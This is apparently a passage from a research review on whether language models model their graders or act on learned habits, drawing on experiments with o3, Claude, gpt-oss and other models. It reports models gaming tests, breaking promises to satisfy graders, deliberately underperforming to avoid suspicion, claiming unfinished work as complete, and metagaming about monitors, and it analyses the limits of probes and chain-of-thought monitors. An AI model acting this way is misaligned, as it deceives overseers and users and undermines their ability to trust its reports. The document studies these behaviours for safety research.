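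### Four points in o3's training

The main experiment compared four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, all three points of style and both ways of assigning the preferences. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Some were ordinary exercises. In others the model wrote code while facing a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, and the team scored only the style of its code.

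On average over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the first and last checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or European law. The estimated probability of an increase, which accounts for the limited number of samples, was 1.000 in all three cases. The comparisons without the grader changed much less. Their probabilities of an increase were 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against European law and 0.98 for users against European law, so the last may also have risen slightly.

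This pattern is hard to explain as a general increase in responsiveness to anyone's wishes. If training had made o3 better at absorbing documents and acting on them, the model should also have become more sensitive to conflicts between users and its developer. If training had only added habits, later checkpoints might have had a stronger preferred style, but swapping the grader's preference would not have changed that style more than it did in earlier checkpoints.

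The increase was clear for all three grader comparisons on the short programming tasks, and also on a task in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. On a set of real programming exercises, the probabilities of an increase were only 0.60–0.81. On a set that mixed code with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The reason is unknown, but the model may think less about graders on the last two sets, or be less likely to recall the documents.

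### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the team then applied the same method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task even by secretly breaking the rules, while OpenAI's leadership wants the model to admit failure. The other set swaps these preferences. The model is then asked to write some code, which it can't do without an editing tool. The supervisor grants permission for the tool only if the model promises never to use it, so the model must either keep its promise and fail or break it and finish. The first two columns of figures show how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 runs for each condition.

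| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds gap is

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2,

and for the early one it is

ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) ≈ −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75.

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

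A habit of finishing tasks no matter what could explain why the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, but not why the rate fell to 9% after it read that the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at roughly the higher rate before reading any documents. The documents about completion changed little, perhaps because the model already expected the grader to reward it. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more salient to both checkpoints.

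A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, showed the same pattern, but the gap at the late checkpoint was much wider. In one late run on the first test, which the team picked as a clear example, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its code would fail the grader's tests if it stayed honest, and it broke its promise. A model that followed the grader only as a guide to its developers' wishes would have had no reason to break it.

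### What else could widen the gap?

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the increase in the style experiments. The increase remained when they measured it in percentage points, included garbled responses, or compared only answers with similar amounts of reasoning. When asked directly, every checkpoint stated the grader's preferences almost perfectly. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for all four authorities.

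The most serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint reasons about the documents more often. Even among the longest reasoning on the dilemma tasks, about 1% mentioned the documents' claims at the early checkpoint and 11% at the late one. The team repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and got none wrong. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each comparison involving the grader. But the filter removed about 99% of the early checkpoint's answers on the dilemma tasks and eliminated several sets of tasks completely, so this check uses relatively few early examples.

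The filter also does not ensure that the model recalled both sides of the conflict that the experimenters built into the documents. In their written reasoning, the checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned those of users, the leadership or European law. If the model recalled only that graders like single quotation marks, it might have used them because it took the grader's taste as a sign of good code, or of what users want. That would be belief transfer again, which the opposed beliefs were meant to rule out. The honesty experiment is less open to this objection, at least in runs like the one above, where the model recalled both preferences and followed the grader's.

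Selective recall may itself be a sign of a model's goals. The three organisms also recalled their own target's preferences best. In the most extreme case, the organism trained to please the leadership answered correctly about European law only 27% of the time after learning the two preferences together. A copy taught only the European preference, from the same documents, answered almost perfectly. So forgetting someone's wishes can be part of not serving them, but it makes the gap a less direct measure of how a model resolves a conflict it has detected.

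Another possibility is that graders are closer in meaning to programming than users or executives are, so a better programmer thinks of graders more readily. The team proposes setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even closer to programming, but has not yet run this test. The increase on the dilemma tasks counts somewhat against this explanation, although those tasks also involve code.

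The probabilities near 1 also account only for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of answers from each copy, not for how the result might vary if the team finetuned the copies again or OpenAI repeated the whole training run. In a check on a smaller model, five repetitions of one finetuning gave results within 6 points of each other, but any two repetitions shared more than 80% of their documents. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret than finding a large one, because the team had to adjust its documents and training method many times before the beliefs reliably affected behavior.

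Finetuning may also stop working as a way to change models' beliefs if they learn to recognize implanted ones. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, in which a model wrote that the information about its grader might be a red herring. The search could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

### After training to cheat

The team also tested two more models, whose flaws it had not created. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests, and both had learned to do so. If the training had taught them only to alter tests, new beliefs about whether a grader likes lists should have affected them no more than the original models.

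On the short programming tasks, the average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures cover only the choice between compact lists and loops, but the other two style choices showed the same trend. Redwood Research had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with its larger rise.

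The documents did not mention altering tests, so the shift looks like a general tendency to satisfy graders. Another result supports this reading. After the finetuning on documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b altered test files, the trick it had practiced, in only 2% of runs, no more than the original model. But it was still much more likely than the original to pass a test that no honest program could pass (39% against 16%), usually by writing a special case for that one input.

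Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found less generalization in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Training it in exploitable coding environments raised its rate of cheating on impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%. But its cheating rose only slightly on short writing tasks whose prompts disclosed a flawed scoring rule, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. If the model had just acquired a general aim of pleasing graders, it should have exploited such openly described flaws more. However, the original model already cheated often on these tasks, which left less room for an increase, and stating a scoring rule in the prompt has the drawbacks already described.

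The same team first trained other copies to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained them in the coding environments. These copies also learned to cheat at coding, but they exploited the disclosed scoring rules only about half as often as the copy trained without the written rules. Their cheating seems to have stayed partly limited to the kind of task where they learned it. A large gap on coding tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats its evaluators on other tasks.

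### The word or its meaning

A model might respond to the word "grader" without knowing what a grader does. If reinforcement learning has strengthened whatever the model does after mentions of graders and rewards, a document full of those mentions could change its behavior more than a document about users would. The earlier experiments with o3 raised a similar doubt, because o3 exploited a hint labeled "score" but not one labeled "cost".

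Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove a habit, however. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when they were rewritten as math problems. Within 60 steps of training, its rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82%. The behavior spread somewhat to requests written as code, but barely to requests written as stories or beginning with "Hypothetically". Because the reward also depended on the form of the request, a habit tied to mathematical phrasing and an accurate model of the judge would both produce this result.

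To tell a policy that models its grader from one with a habit tied to the word "grader", an experimenter has to change the prompt's wording while keeping what it implies about reward, and then keep the wording while changing what it implies. The first prompt could describe the scoring process without calling it a grader, or give the grader an unfamiliar name. A policy that models its grader should still act on the grader's preferences if it understands the description, whereas the habit should weaken. The second prompt could keep the familiar word but make clear that the grader is off duty and nobody will score this answer. The habit should then continue, but a policy that cares only about the current score has no reason to follow the grader's taste, provided that it believes the prompt. If it suspects that someone is scoring the answer anyway, it may keep pleasing the grader, and its behavior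 would look the same as the habit.

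## What do stated reasoning and internal activity reveal?

A model that suspects someone is scoring its answer sometimes writes this in its chain of thought. When it doesn't, the suspicion may still be detectable in its activations. Researchers have searched both for signs that models think about their evaluators. In nearly all of this work the evaluator is an automated grader or monitor, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models treat human raters.

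### Thoughts about graders in o3

In a metagaming study that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. They ran an automated monitor over chains of thought from successive checkpoints to flag reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. They also devised measures for particular test environments and reviewed many transcripts by hand.

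In one transcript, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using it anyway, but realized that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code run, and decided to comply. In another, the model was under pressure to falsify a log. It guessed that a language model might score how believable its answer was and that "the training environment" might look for certain keywords, but it also called the situation an evaluation.

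Because models blur these categories, Schoen and Nitishinskaya separate metagaming from awareness of alignment evaluations, the narrower belief among models that they are being tested for good conduct. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use. It might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch a violation, which could happen in any of the three settings. A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. It might correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, however dangerous.

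During training, metagaming rose on both alignment and capabilities evaluations, but the model voiced more awareness of being in an alignment evaluation only on the alignment ones. There, the share of samples in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. On the capabilities evaluations, which consisted of hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Getting better at spotting alignment tests would therefore not explain why the model thought more about graders while doing engineering. By the end of the stretch, the monitor found metagaming in 54.9% of samples on the log test and 62.1% on an impossible programming task.

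On the log test, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the rise there can't be explained by the model writing more and so having more chances to mention a grader. In another test, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not when they reversed the rule so that low scores blocked deployment. A general increase in reasoning should have raised it in both versions. The model also hardly improved at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked, so training seems to have changed how readily it thought about evaluation more than how well it could recognize an evaluation.

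The model also came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the scenario that observed or scored it. These words look ordinary, and finding them took extensive manual review. GPT-5 similarly applied "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, to nearly anything connected with safety or evaluation. A search for "grader" would miss all of these uses, and a count of "scoreboard" could mislead because the word's meaning shifted between checkpoints.

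In real use, the measured rates are tiny. OpenAI sampled recent internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two figures aren't comparable because they count different units and come from different models. Both are closer to minimums than estimates, because people reviewed only what the monitor had flagged. Several things could explain why these rates are so far below the 54.9% on the log test. The models in use had been through safety training, which may have removed such reasoning or only stopped the model from writing it down. Most traffic is probably also easier than the tests. Even before safety training, models showed almost no metagaming on very simple programming exercises and single chat questions, but a good deal when fixing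 bugs in a codebase.

### Outside of what?

One critic argued online that the concept of metagaming has no clear boundary. A language model has to infer what process produced the text it receives, and a researcher could always have written that text as a test, so considering this possibility is part of understanding the prompt. In the critic's view, the "scenario" that the model's thoughts are supposed to stay inside exists mainly in the researcher's mind. The critic added that a model trying not to metagame would have to reason about what its overseers expected, which would itself be metagaming.

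Schoen agreed that the definition is loose and needs work, but he defended the cases it was meant to capture. He argued that a model is plainly reasoning about something other than the task if it decides not to cheat on a capabilities task because an action monitor might be watching, when the task never mentions one. He also pointed out that the study describes metagaming as useful reasoning that is not harmful in itself.

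The critic is right that the boundary of metagaming is vague, and a stricter monitor might have found it in 30% of the log samples instead of 55%. The rise from early to late checkpoints is harder to dismiss, because a vague definition applied equally to both should not by itself produce a trend. For the question of habits, the more important limit is that metagaming includes any thought about oversight. Reasoning about whether a person will read the answer counts as metagaming, even if the model cannot predict what that person would reward or is not trying to please them.

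### From a thought to an action

A thought about a grader can accompany an action without causing it. Suppose a model attempts 50 hard tasks and 50 easy ones. It cheats on 90% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, whether or not it has mentioned a grader. It mentions one in 40 of the hard runs and 10 of the easy runs. Among the 50 runs that mention a grader, it cheats in

40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 37, or 74%.

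Among the other 50, it cheats in

10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 13, or 26%.

The thought looks as though it nearly triples the cheating, yet in this invented case it has no effect at all. Difficulty produces both.

In one test, o3 filled in a private survey that would determine what powers it received in a later deployment, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse them. Over training, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what would be rewarded. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began. If thinking about oversight had consistently made the model more honest or more deceptive, the rate should have ended lower or higher. Those thoughts may have had different effects in different runs, or the model may have been justifying actions it would have taken anyway. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reason for the misaligned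 actions can't be read directly from the chain of thought.

Some of a model's stated thoughts do affect its behavior. In earlier work on the finished o3, remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often the model misbehaved. Researchers can check for this by deleting or rewriting a thought and letting the model continue from there. If the action stays the same, that sentence probably didn't affect it, though the belief behind the sentence might have.

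Models can also target a grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about graders in 30–32% of the transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions that targeted the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore had the action without the reasoning. Either the model acted on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or it had learned the behavior as a habit.

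### What Claude left unsaid

Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote about graders early in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its testing before release, describes an early snapshot adding a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks", such as whether the post contained a discount code and no hashtags. The user had asked for these things anyway, so serving the grader and serving the user required much the same actions. The two differed in another case, where a user wanted something scheduled for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking about the date, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier one.

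Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, so it looked for unwritten reasoning in the activations. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions, on 50 random model-written tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description concerned a grader or a scoring rubric. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic classed the awareness as "exploitative" in 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, meaning that the model seemed to adapt its behavior to game the grader.

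These figures confirm the claim that others have repeated from the card, but they need the caveats Anthropic attached to them. It calls the work preliminary, warns that the rate is an average over training and may not fit the released model, and thinks it could be an underestimate. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the sampling. If a model thinks about its grader at 1% of its tokens, the chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one of them is

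1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

so most such episodes would escape. False alarms work in the other direction. If the tool and classifier wrongly reported a grader at one token in a thousand, and one report were enough to count an episode, they would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the tool wasn't simply inventing these descriptions, but it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

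Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, examines grader awareness that the model does not write down. The researchers studied a version that differed from the final model in important ways, and focused on training environments for coding. They sorted these environments in advance by how much the prompts and objectives risked "grader hacking", which means exploiting graders that are themselves language models. Unwritten grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. It also increased over training, mainly in those environments. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also detected an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes.

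To check these descriptions, Anthropic built probes from pairs of short prompts. One prompt stated that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that this was a training episode, or that a language-model judge would grade the style. The difference between their activations gives a direction for grader awareness, and activations from high-risk environments lay further along this direction. This makes it less likely that the pattern was an artifact of the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders, which found a feature shared by several flaws in Sheshadri and colleagues' model, failed here, perhaps because awareness of a grader combines too many ideas to appear as a single feature.

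Højmark and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the model tracks more and less hackable environments with distinct internal representations. Anthropic's evidence is narrower. Its staff sorted the prompts by risk, and the model's representation of a grader was stronger for the high-risk group. A model could show this difference without representing how easily a grader can be fooled, if the high-risk prompts contained more hints that a judge would read the answer.

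### Can a habit depend on a judge?

Anthropic then tested whether the representation affected behavior. It chose three mannerisms the model often showed in coding tasks: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. Anthropic believed its graders encouraged these mannerisms, which resemble the closing claims of compliance that Liu and Wang counted.

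The researchers made three steering directions from contrasting prompts like those used for the probes. For the first, they contrasted "The Assistant is writing code:" with a version that mentioned training and grading. For the other two, they contrasted it with versions in which the assistant was exploiting its language-model judge or using a style that exploited one. They then weakened each direction throughout the network while the model worked in high-risk environments, by little enough that text quality hardly suffered.

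When the model was steered against grader awareness, all three mannerisms became less frequent in the text that users would see. Training reward also fell, most of all under the most specific steering direction. The content of the model's solutions and its approach to implementing them changed little, so the effect was mainly on presentation. Anthropic notes that the mannerisms were not obviously desirable.

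The experiment links the mannerisms to a representation of an evaluator, but they could still be habits that this representation triggers. A model might have learned to declare compliance whenever it detects a judge, without representing what the judge likes. The table gives three invented policies and the share of answers in which each would declare compliance.

| Policy | No judge expected | Judge expected to like declarations | Judge expected to dislike them |
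|---|---|---|---|
| Plain habit | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Habit that a judge switches on | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Evaluator modeling | 10% | 60% | 5% |

If steering removes the sense that a judge is present, it moves each policy from the middle column to the left one. The plain habit stays at 60%, while the other two policies fall to 10%. Anthropic's result therefore suggests that a plain habit isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the switched-on habit from evaluator modeling. Testing the condition in the right-hand column would distinguish them. That test requires a model that believes its judge dislikes declarations, and invented documents could instill this belief, as they did in the experiments that changed models' beliefs.

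So a fairly fixed habit can depend on an internal representation of a judge. It wouldn't exactly fit either of the earlier definitions, but it would fail in the way a habit does. For example, the model would keep praising itself even if a new judge hated self-praise.

A steering direction can represent more than the intended idea. This known weakness applies here because one of the directions came from a prompt that mentioned a style designed to exploit a judge. The direction made from the words "training" and "graded" is less open to this objection, and it also reduced the mannerisms.

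A further experiment suggests that more than one mechanism produced the mannerisms. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model. It then made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's messages and adding elements of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The mannerisms became rarer and the reward fell, as they had under steering, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Some of the style must therefore have depended directly on how the prompts looked. A habit tied to the appearance of a training task, and strengthened somewhat by a representation of a judge, would fit all of these results.

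### What probes can and cannot establish

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, more than grader awareness. Evaluation awareness involves knowing less, since a model can recognize a test without knowing what the test rewards. But probes for the two work the same way, and the difficulties with probing for evaluation awareness also apply to grader awareness.

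Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With a_user and a_eval for the activations on the two prompts, the direction and the score for any new activation a are

v = average of (a_user − a_eval), and score = a · v / |v|.

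A low score means the probe classifies the prompt as an evaluation. The probes were tested on real chatbot conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, the probe scored a random benchmark question lower than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of prompts, but not that the information is about being tested. Benchmark questions have a more uniform style than messages from the public, so a direction that tracked tidy wording could also separate them. Heidari and colleagues found that random directions did worse, but that check doesn't rule out style as the explanation.

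Two of the models, from the Olmo family, have public checkpoints from each training stage, so the stages can be compared. The separation already existed in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. It improved when the models learned to imitate good answers, then stayed about the same through training on preferences and on reasoning. But steering along the direction had a larger effect on what the models wrote at each later stage. If this holds up, later training did more to connect the representation to the output than to create it. So finding a representation of an evaluator in a finished model doesn't show that feedback training put it there.

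Probe scores also predicted almost nothing about whether the models' answers would reveal awareness of a test. A language-model judge rated each answer for this awareness from 0 to 3, and the correlation between its ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19. In four of the six models, the correlation was no stronger than for a random direction. These results are weak evidence of a gap between what the models represent internally and what they write, because there was little variation for any probe to predict. At least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated 0, and all the prompts came from the same benchmark. When the researchers steered four of the models toward the evaluation side, the average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Steering can evidently make a model write about evaluators, but this doesn't show that the idea of an evaluator guides its ordinary answers.

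Different methods of measuring whether a model suspects a test can also give different results on the same transcripts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared its probes with the natural language autoencoder and with asking the model how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. The three results were only weakly correlated. When the tests were built from real coding sessions, the probes showed about the same awareness as in real use, while the other two methods showed markedly more. An auditor with only the probes would have concluded that these tests were convincing. Asking the model, however, may prompt a suspicion that it didn't have before.

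Steering on evaluation awareness has given mixed results as well. In 200 test scenarios, Anthropic weakened three directions linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and saw moderately more misaligned behavior, including deception and important omissions. But steering on unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had a similar but smaller effect, and the steering also made the output worse. In o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya sometimes found that steering toward either "evaluation" or "deployment" removed the misaligned actions. They took this as a sign that the model doesn't distinguish evaluation from deployment the way their prompts did. A probe built on the experimenters' distinction can find the model's own distinction only if the two are similar.

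### Which is easier to catch?

Counting outputs should reveal a habit, even one that involves no reasoning, but it may miss evaluator modeling, which may leave traces only inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which only the reasoning revealed what a Claude Mythos model had done. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

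During a coding task, Mythos 5 found the reference solution in the project's history and matched its own work to it, which nothing in the task forbade. In its chain of thought, the model treated this as ordinary engineering, and it didn't mention the reference in its final report. But descriptions of its activations referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic cautions that such descriptions can be invented, and that they show which ideas the model associated with its situation but don't prove that it acted on them.

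In another session, a writer cursed Mythos 5 over its drafting errors. The model's visible reasoning accepted the criticism as legitimate, but its decoded activations described the user as manipulative and abusive. If the decoding is accurate, the model represented something about the user that its text concealed. This is little evidence about rater modeling, though, because judging how someone behaves is different from predicting what they will approve of.

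Both expectations have exceptions. Evaluator modeling is sometimes obvious from outputs. Højmark and colleagues report that on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples. A habit can also come with stated reasoning. This seems to have happened when Williams and colleagues' policy wrote justifications for harmful advice that training had already taught it to give. A habit that appears only with a small group of users will barely change an average over all users.

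The more serious failure comes when auditors make the same mistakes as the evaluators. An auditor can count bold type without judgment but has to recognize a confident error to count it, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. Auditors with the same weakness would find few errors and report that the model was accurate. Adding more of these auditors would hardly help. Three auditors who each miss 60% of errors independently would all miss the same error only about 22% of the time (0.6³), but if the same tone misleads them all on the same errors, they would still miss 60% together.

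Looking inside the model doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to interpret the activations. In both of Anthropic's studies of grader awareness, Claude-based classifiers did much of the interpreting. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted online, objects that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, a Claude-based grader might reward a flourish because it reads as conscientious. A Claude-based classifier that later sees the flourish in a transcript, or a description of the thinking behind it, may read it the same way and label the reasoning benign. Flourishes don't affect a program that checks whether the claimed work was done, or a person who reruns the tests, but both can check only the parts of an answer that have a definite result.

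## What happens outside training?

Nobody scores most of what a model writes once people are using it. Its readers may want something quite different from what the raters or graders in training wanted, and the model may mistake an ordinary request for a test. A learned habit persists through all of these changes, while a policy that models its evaluator should respond to them. The earlier comparison did not establish what such a policy would do with no evaluator at all.

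Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeking policy may well act as though it were still in training, by considering only the possibility that it is. Suppose a policy wants only a high score, sees a 1% chance that anyone will score its answer, and could raise that score by 0.3 by gaming it. Gaming would add 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to its expected score, and the policy has nothing to lose in the other 99% of cases. It should therefore game the score however unlikely the scoring is.

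Now suppose the policy also cares somewhat about users, so that gaming an answer nobody scores costs it 0.1. If g is the probability of a score, gaming pays only when

0.3g > 0.1(1 − g), or g > 0.25.

This policy would behave well in most conversations and game anything that looked enough like a test. A policy with two sets of habits, one for ordinary prompts and one for prompts that look like tests, could behave the same way.

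### A model that cheats on tests but not at work

The critic who found the concept of metagaming too vague has argued that current models behave in roughly this divided way. He starts from a puzzle about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By his account, the model cheated so often in tests by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Because METR's tasks look somewhat like real programming work, someone who knew only this result would expect the model to look for a way to cheat on every job, which would make it nearly useless.

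Yet the critic uses the model almost every day and can't recall clearly seeing it cheat. He often discusses software design with it, where there is no answer key and he doesn't know the best answer himself. A model that treated the discussion as a test might search the web for what the developers eventually decided, but this one doesn't. When he asks for code, it writes the code without changing the tests. It is more likely to follow his instructions too literally than to look for a way around them. He also points out that his software has users who would complain if the model's advice were bad, and that businesses with a lot to lose pay for these models.

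The faults he does see are habits, such as stock phrases and remarks about the model's own honesty. Claude Fable 5 can agree that one of its stylistic tricks doesn't work on him and explain why, adding correct details he never supplied, but it then has great difficulty avoiding the trick. He blames the easily satisfied kind of judge described earlier, which never required the model to connect the trick with its information about a particular reader. A more worrying model would detect that displays of virtue put this reader off and impress him some other way. He thinks developers could already train such a model if they wanted to. Williams and colleagues' policy, which gave dependent users different advice from everyone else, was a crude version of such a model.

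His evidence is one person's experience, and he admits seeing lesser faults that may come from training, such as a model not mentioning flaws in its work that it probably knew about. His evidence also can't rule out evaluator modeling that never shows in the output. But it counts against the idea that models seek reward in every context, because a model that did would waste a lot of effort on strategies that can't succeed in ordinary use.

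### What makes a task look graded

The critic's explanation is that models recognize the kind of task that gets graded and behave differently on it. He thinks anyone could tell benchmark questions from his own messages almost perfectly on the first try, and that a language model has far more practice at working out where a text came from. It might even recognize him by his style, and as far as he knows, he doesn't appear in any training task.

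Weak clues are enough if there are many of them. If the clues are independent, a model could combine them as

odds of a graded task = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …,

where each LR is the number of times likelier a clue is in graded tasks than in ordinary use. Suppose a model fresh from training starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its task is graded. It then sees seven clues, such as a typing error or a change of mind, each three times likelier in ordinary use. The odds fall to 99 / 3⁷ ≈ 0.045, a probability of about 4%. If the user then adds a running score, and running scores are 20 times likelier in graded tasks, the probability jumps to about 48%. In the example above, that would take the policy past its threshold of 25%. The network needn't do this sum explicitly. A habit that starts when enough of the same clues are present would look much the same.

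Models may find graded tasks easier to recognize than safety tests. People who write safety tests try to make them look like real use, and can change them whenever models learn to spot them. People who write training tasks have no reason to disguise the grading. They want the model to understand what counts as success, because it learns nothing from a task it can't attempt. School exams are recognizable in the same way. The critic recalls a history teacher whose correct multiple-choice answers were longer than the wrong ones, so he chose the longest when he didn't know the answer, but he doesn't look for a hidden rubric when a manager gives him work.

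His informal comparison supports this account. He sometimes had a model propose solutions, sent each one to a language-model judge, and gave the model the judge's score. The model optimized for the score and ignored everything else he wanted. When he removed the score and showed the model the judge's rubric as a guide to his wishes, the solutions were perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard but much better by his. He did not study this systematically, and removing the score took away both the appearance of a test and the feedback that would show the model which tricks raise the score.

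Ordinary users can create the same conditions by unintentionally giving a model a flawed grader. *Chasing the Public Score* studied users who supervise a coding agent mainly by asking it to raise a visible score. The score is computed on a file whose correct answers are in the workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within 10 rounds. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the o3 checkpoints that exploited hints about their score were willing to work through increasingly difficult hints.

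The critic is most surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol's skill carries over to ordinary work better than its cheating does. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the metagaming study, doubts that this needs much explaining. He says developers commonly have models grade other models' work against model-written rubrics, and he would be surprised if they never did so for software design. Others have speculated that a late stage of training rewards both skill and good conduct on prompts that resemble real use. If so, the model's good behavior at work also comes partly from evaluators, and it may be only as reliable as their judgment.

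### What goes wrong on long, difficult jobs

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes much worse behavior in use. Greenblatt worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large jobs that they carried out unsupervised. The models skipped parts of a job and then reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts and those where completeness was hard to check. Their reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and omitted or played down what they hadn't.

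In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that a user could interrupt it partway. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new machines and got error messages showing that the script had failed, but said the task was done.

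When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Telling it in advance to be thorough worked less well. He told it to follow a checklist and didn't let it stop until it wrote that it had, but it sometimes wrote this when it was false. It also cited a lack of time when there was no time limit. On some kinds of very difficult task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Other models that reviewed the work usually found the cheating if he told them what to look for, but persuasive write-ups often led them to overstate what the first model had achieved.

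Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks the models try to look successful across many kinds of task, mostly from a mix of motives that scored well in training rather than one coherent aim. He doubts that they intend sabotage, and mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. He warns that the jobs he gives them are unusually difficult and autonomous, and expects fewer problems when people work closely with a model on typical programming.

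The critic accepts these observations but classes the behaviors as reflexes. The model can see that Greenblatt dislikes exaggerated claims, and it makes them anyway. That fits a habit, and so does the prompt confession, since a policy trying to keep his approval should have expected the question. (Training may also have punished direct lies more than omissions.)

Some of the behavior was adaptable, though. When Greenblatt ruled out one excuse for stopping early, the models found others. By the criterion used here, this is still compatible with a rater-pleasing habit, because the models were adapting to an obstacle and not to evidence about what their evaluator wanted. Their treatment of different evaluators looks more like evaluator modeling. They argued with AI reviewers who pointed out missing work, but responded much more readily when a human user only hinted at it. They may have expected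 excuses to work on AI reviewers but not on users, or they may simply have learned to defer to users.

### How far apart are the two sides?

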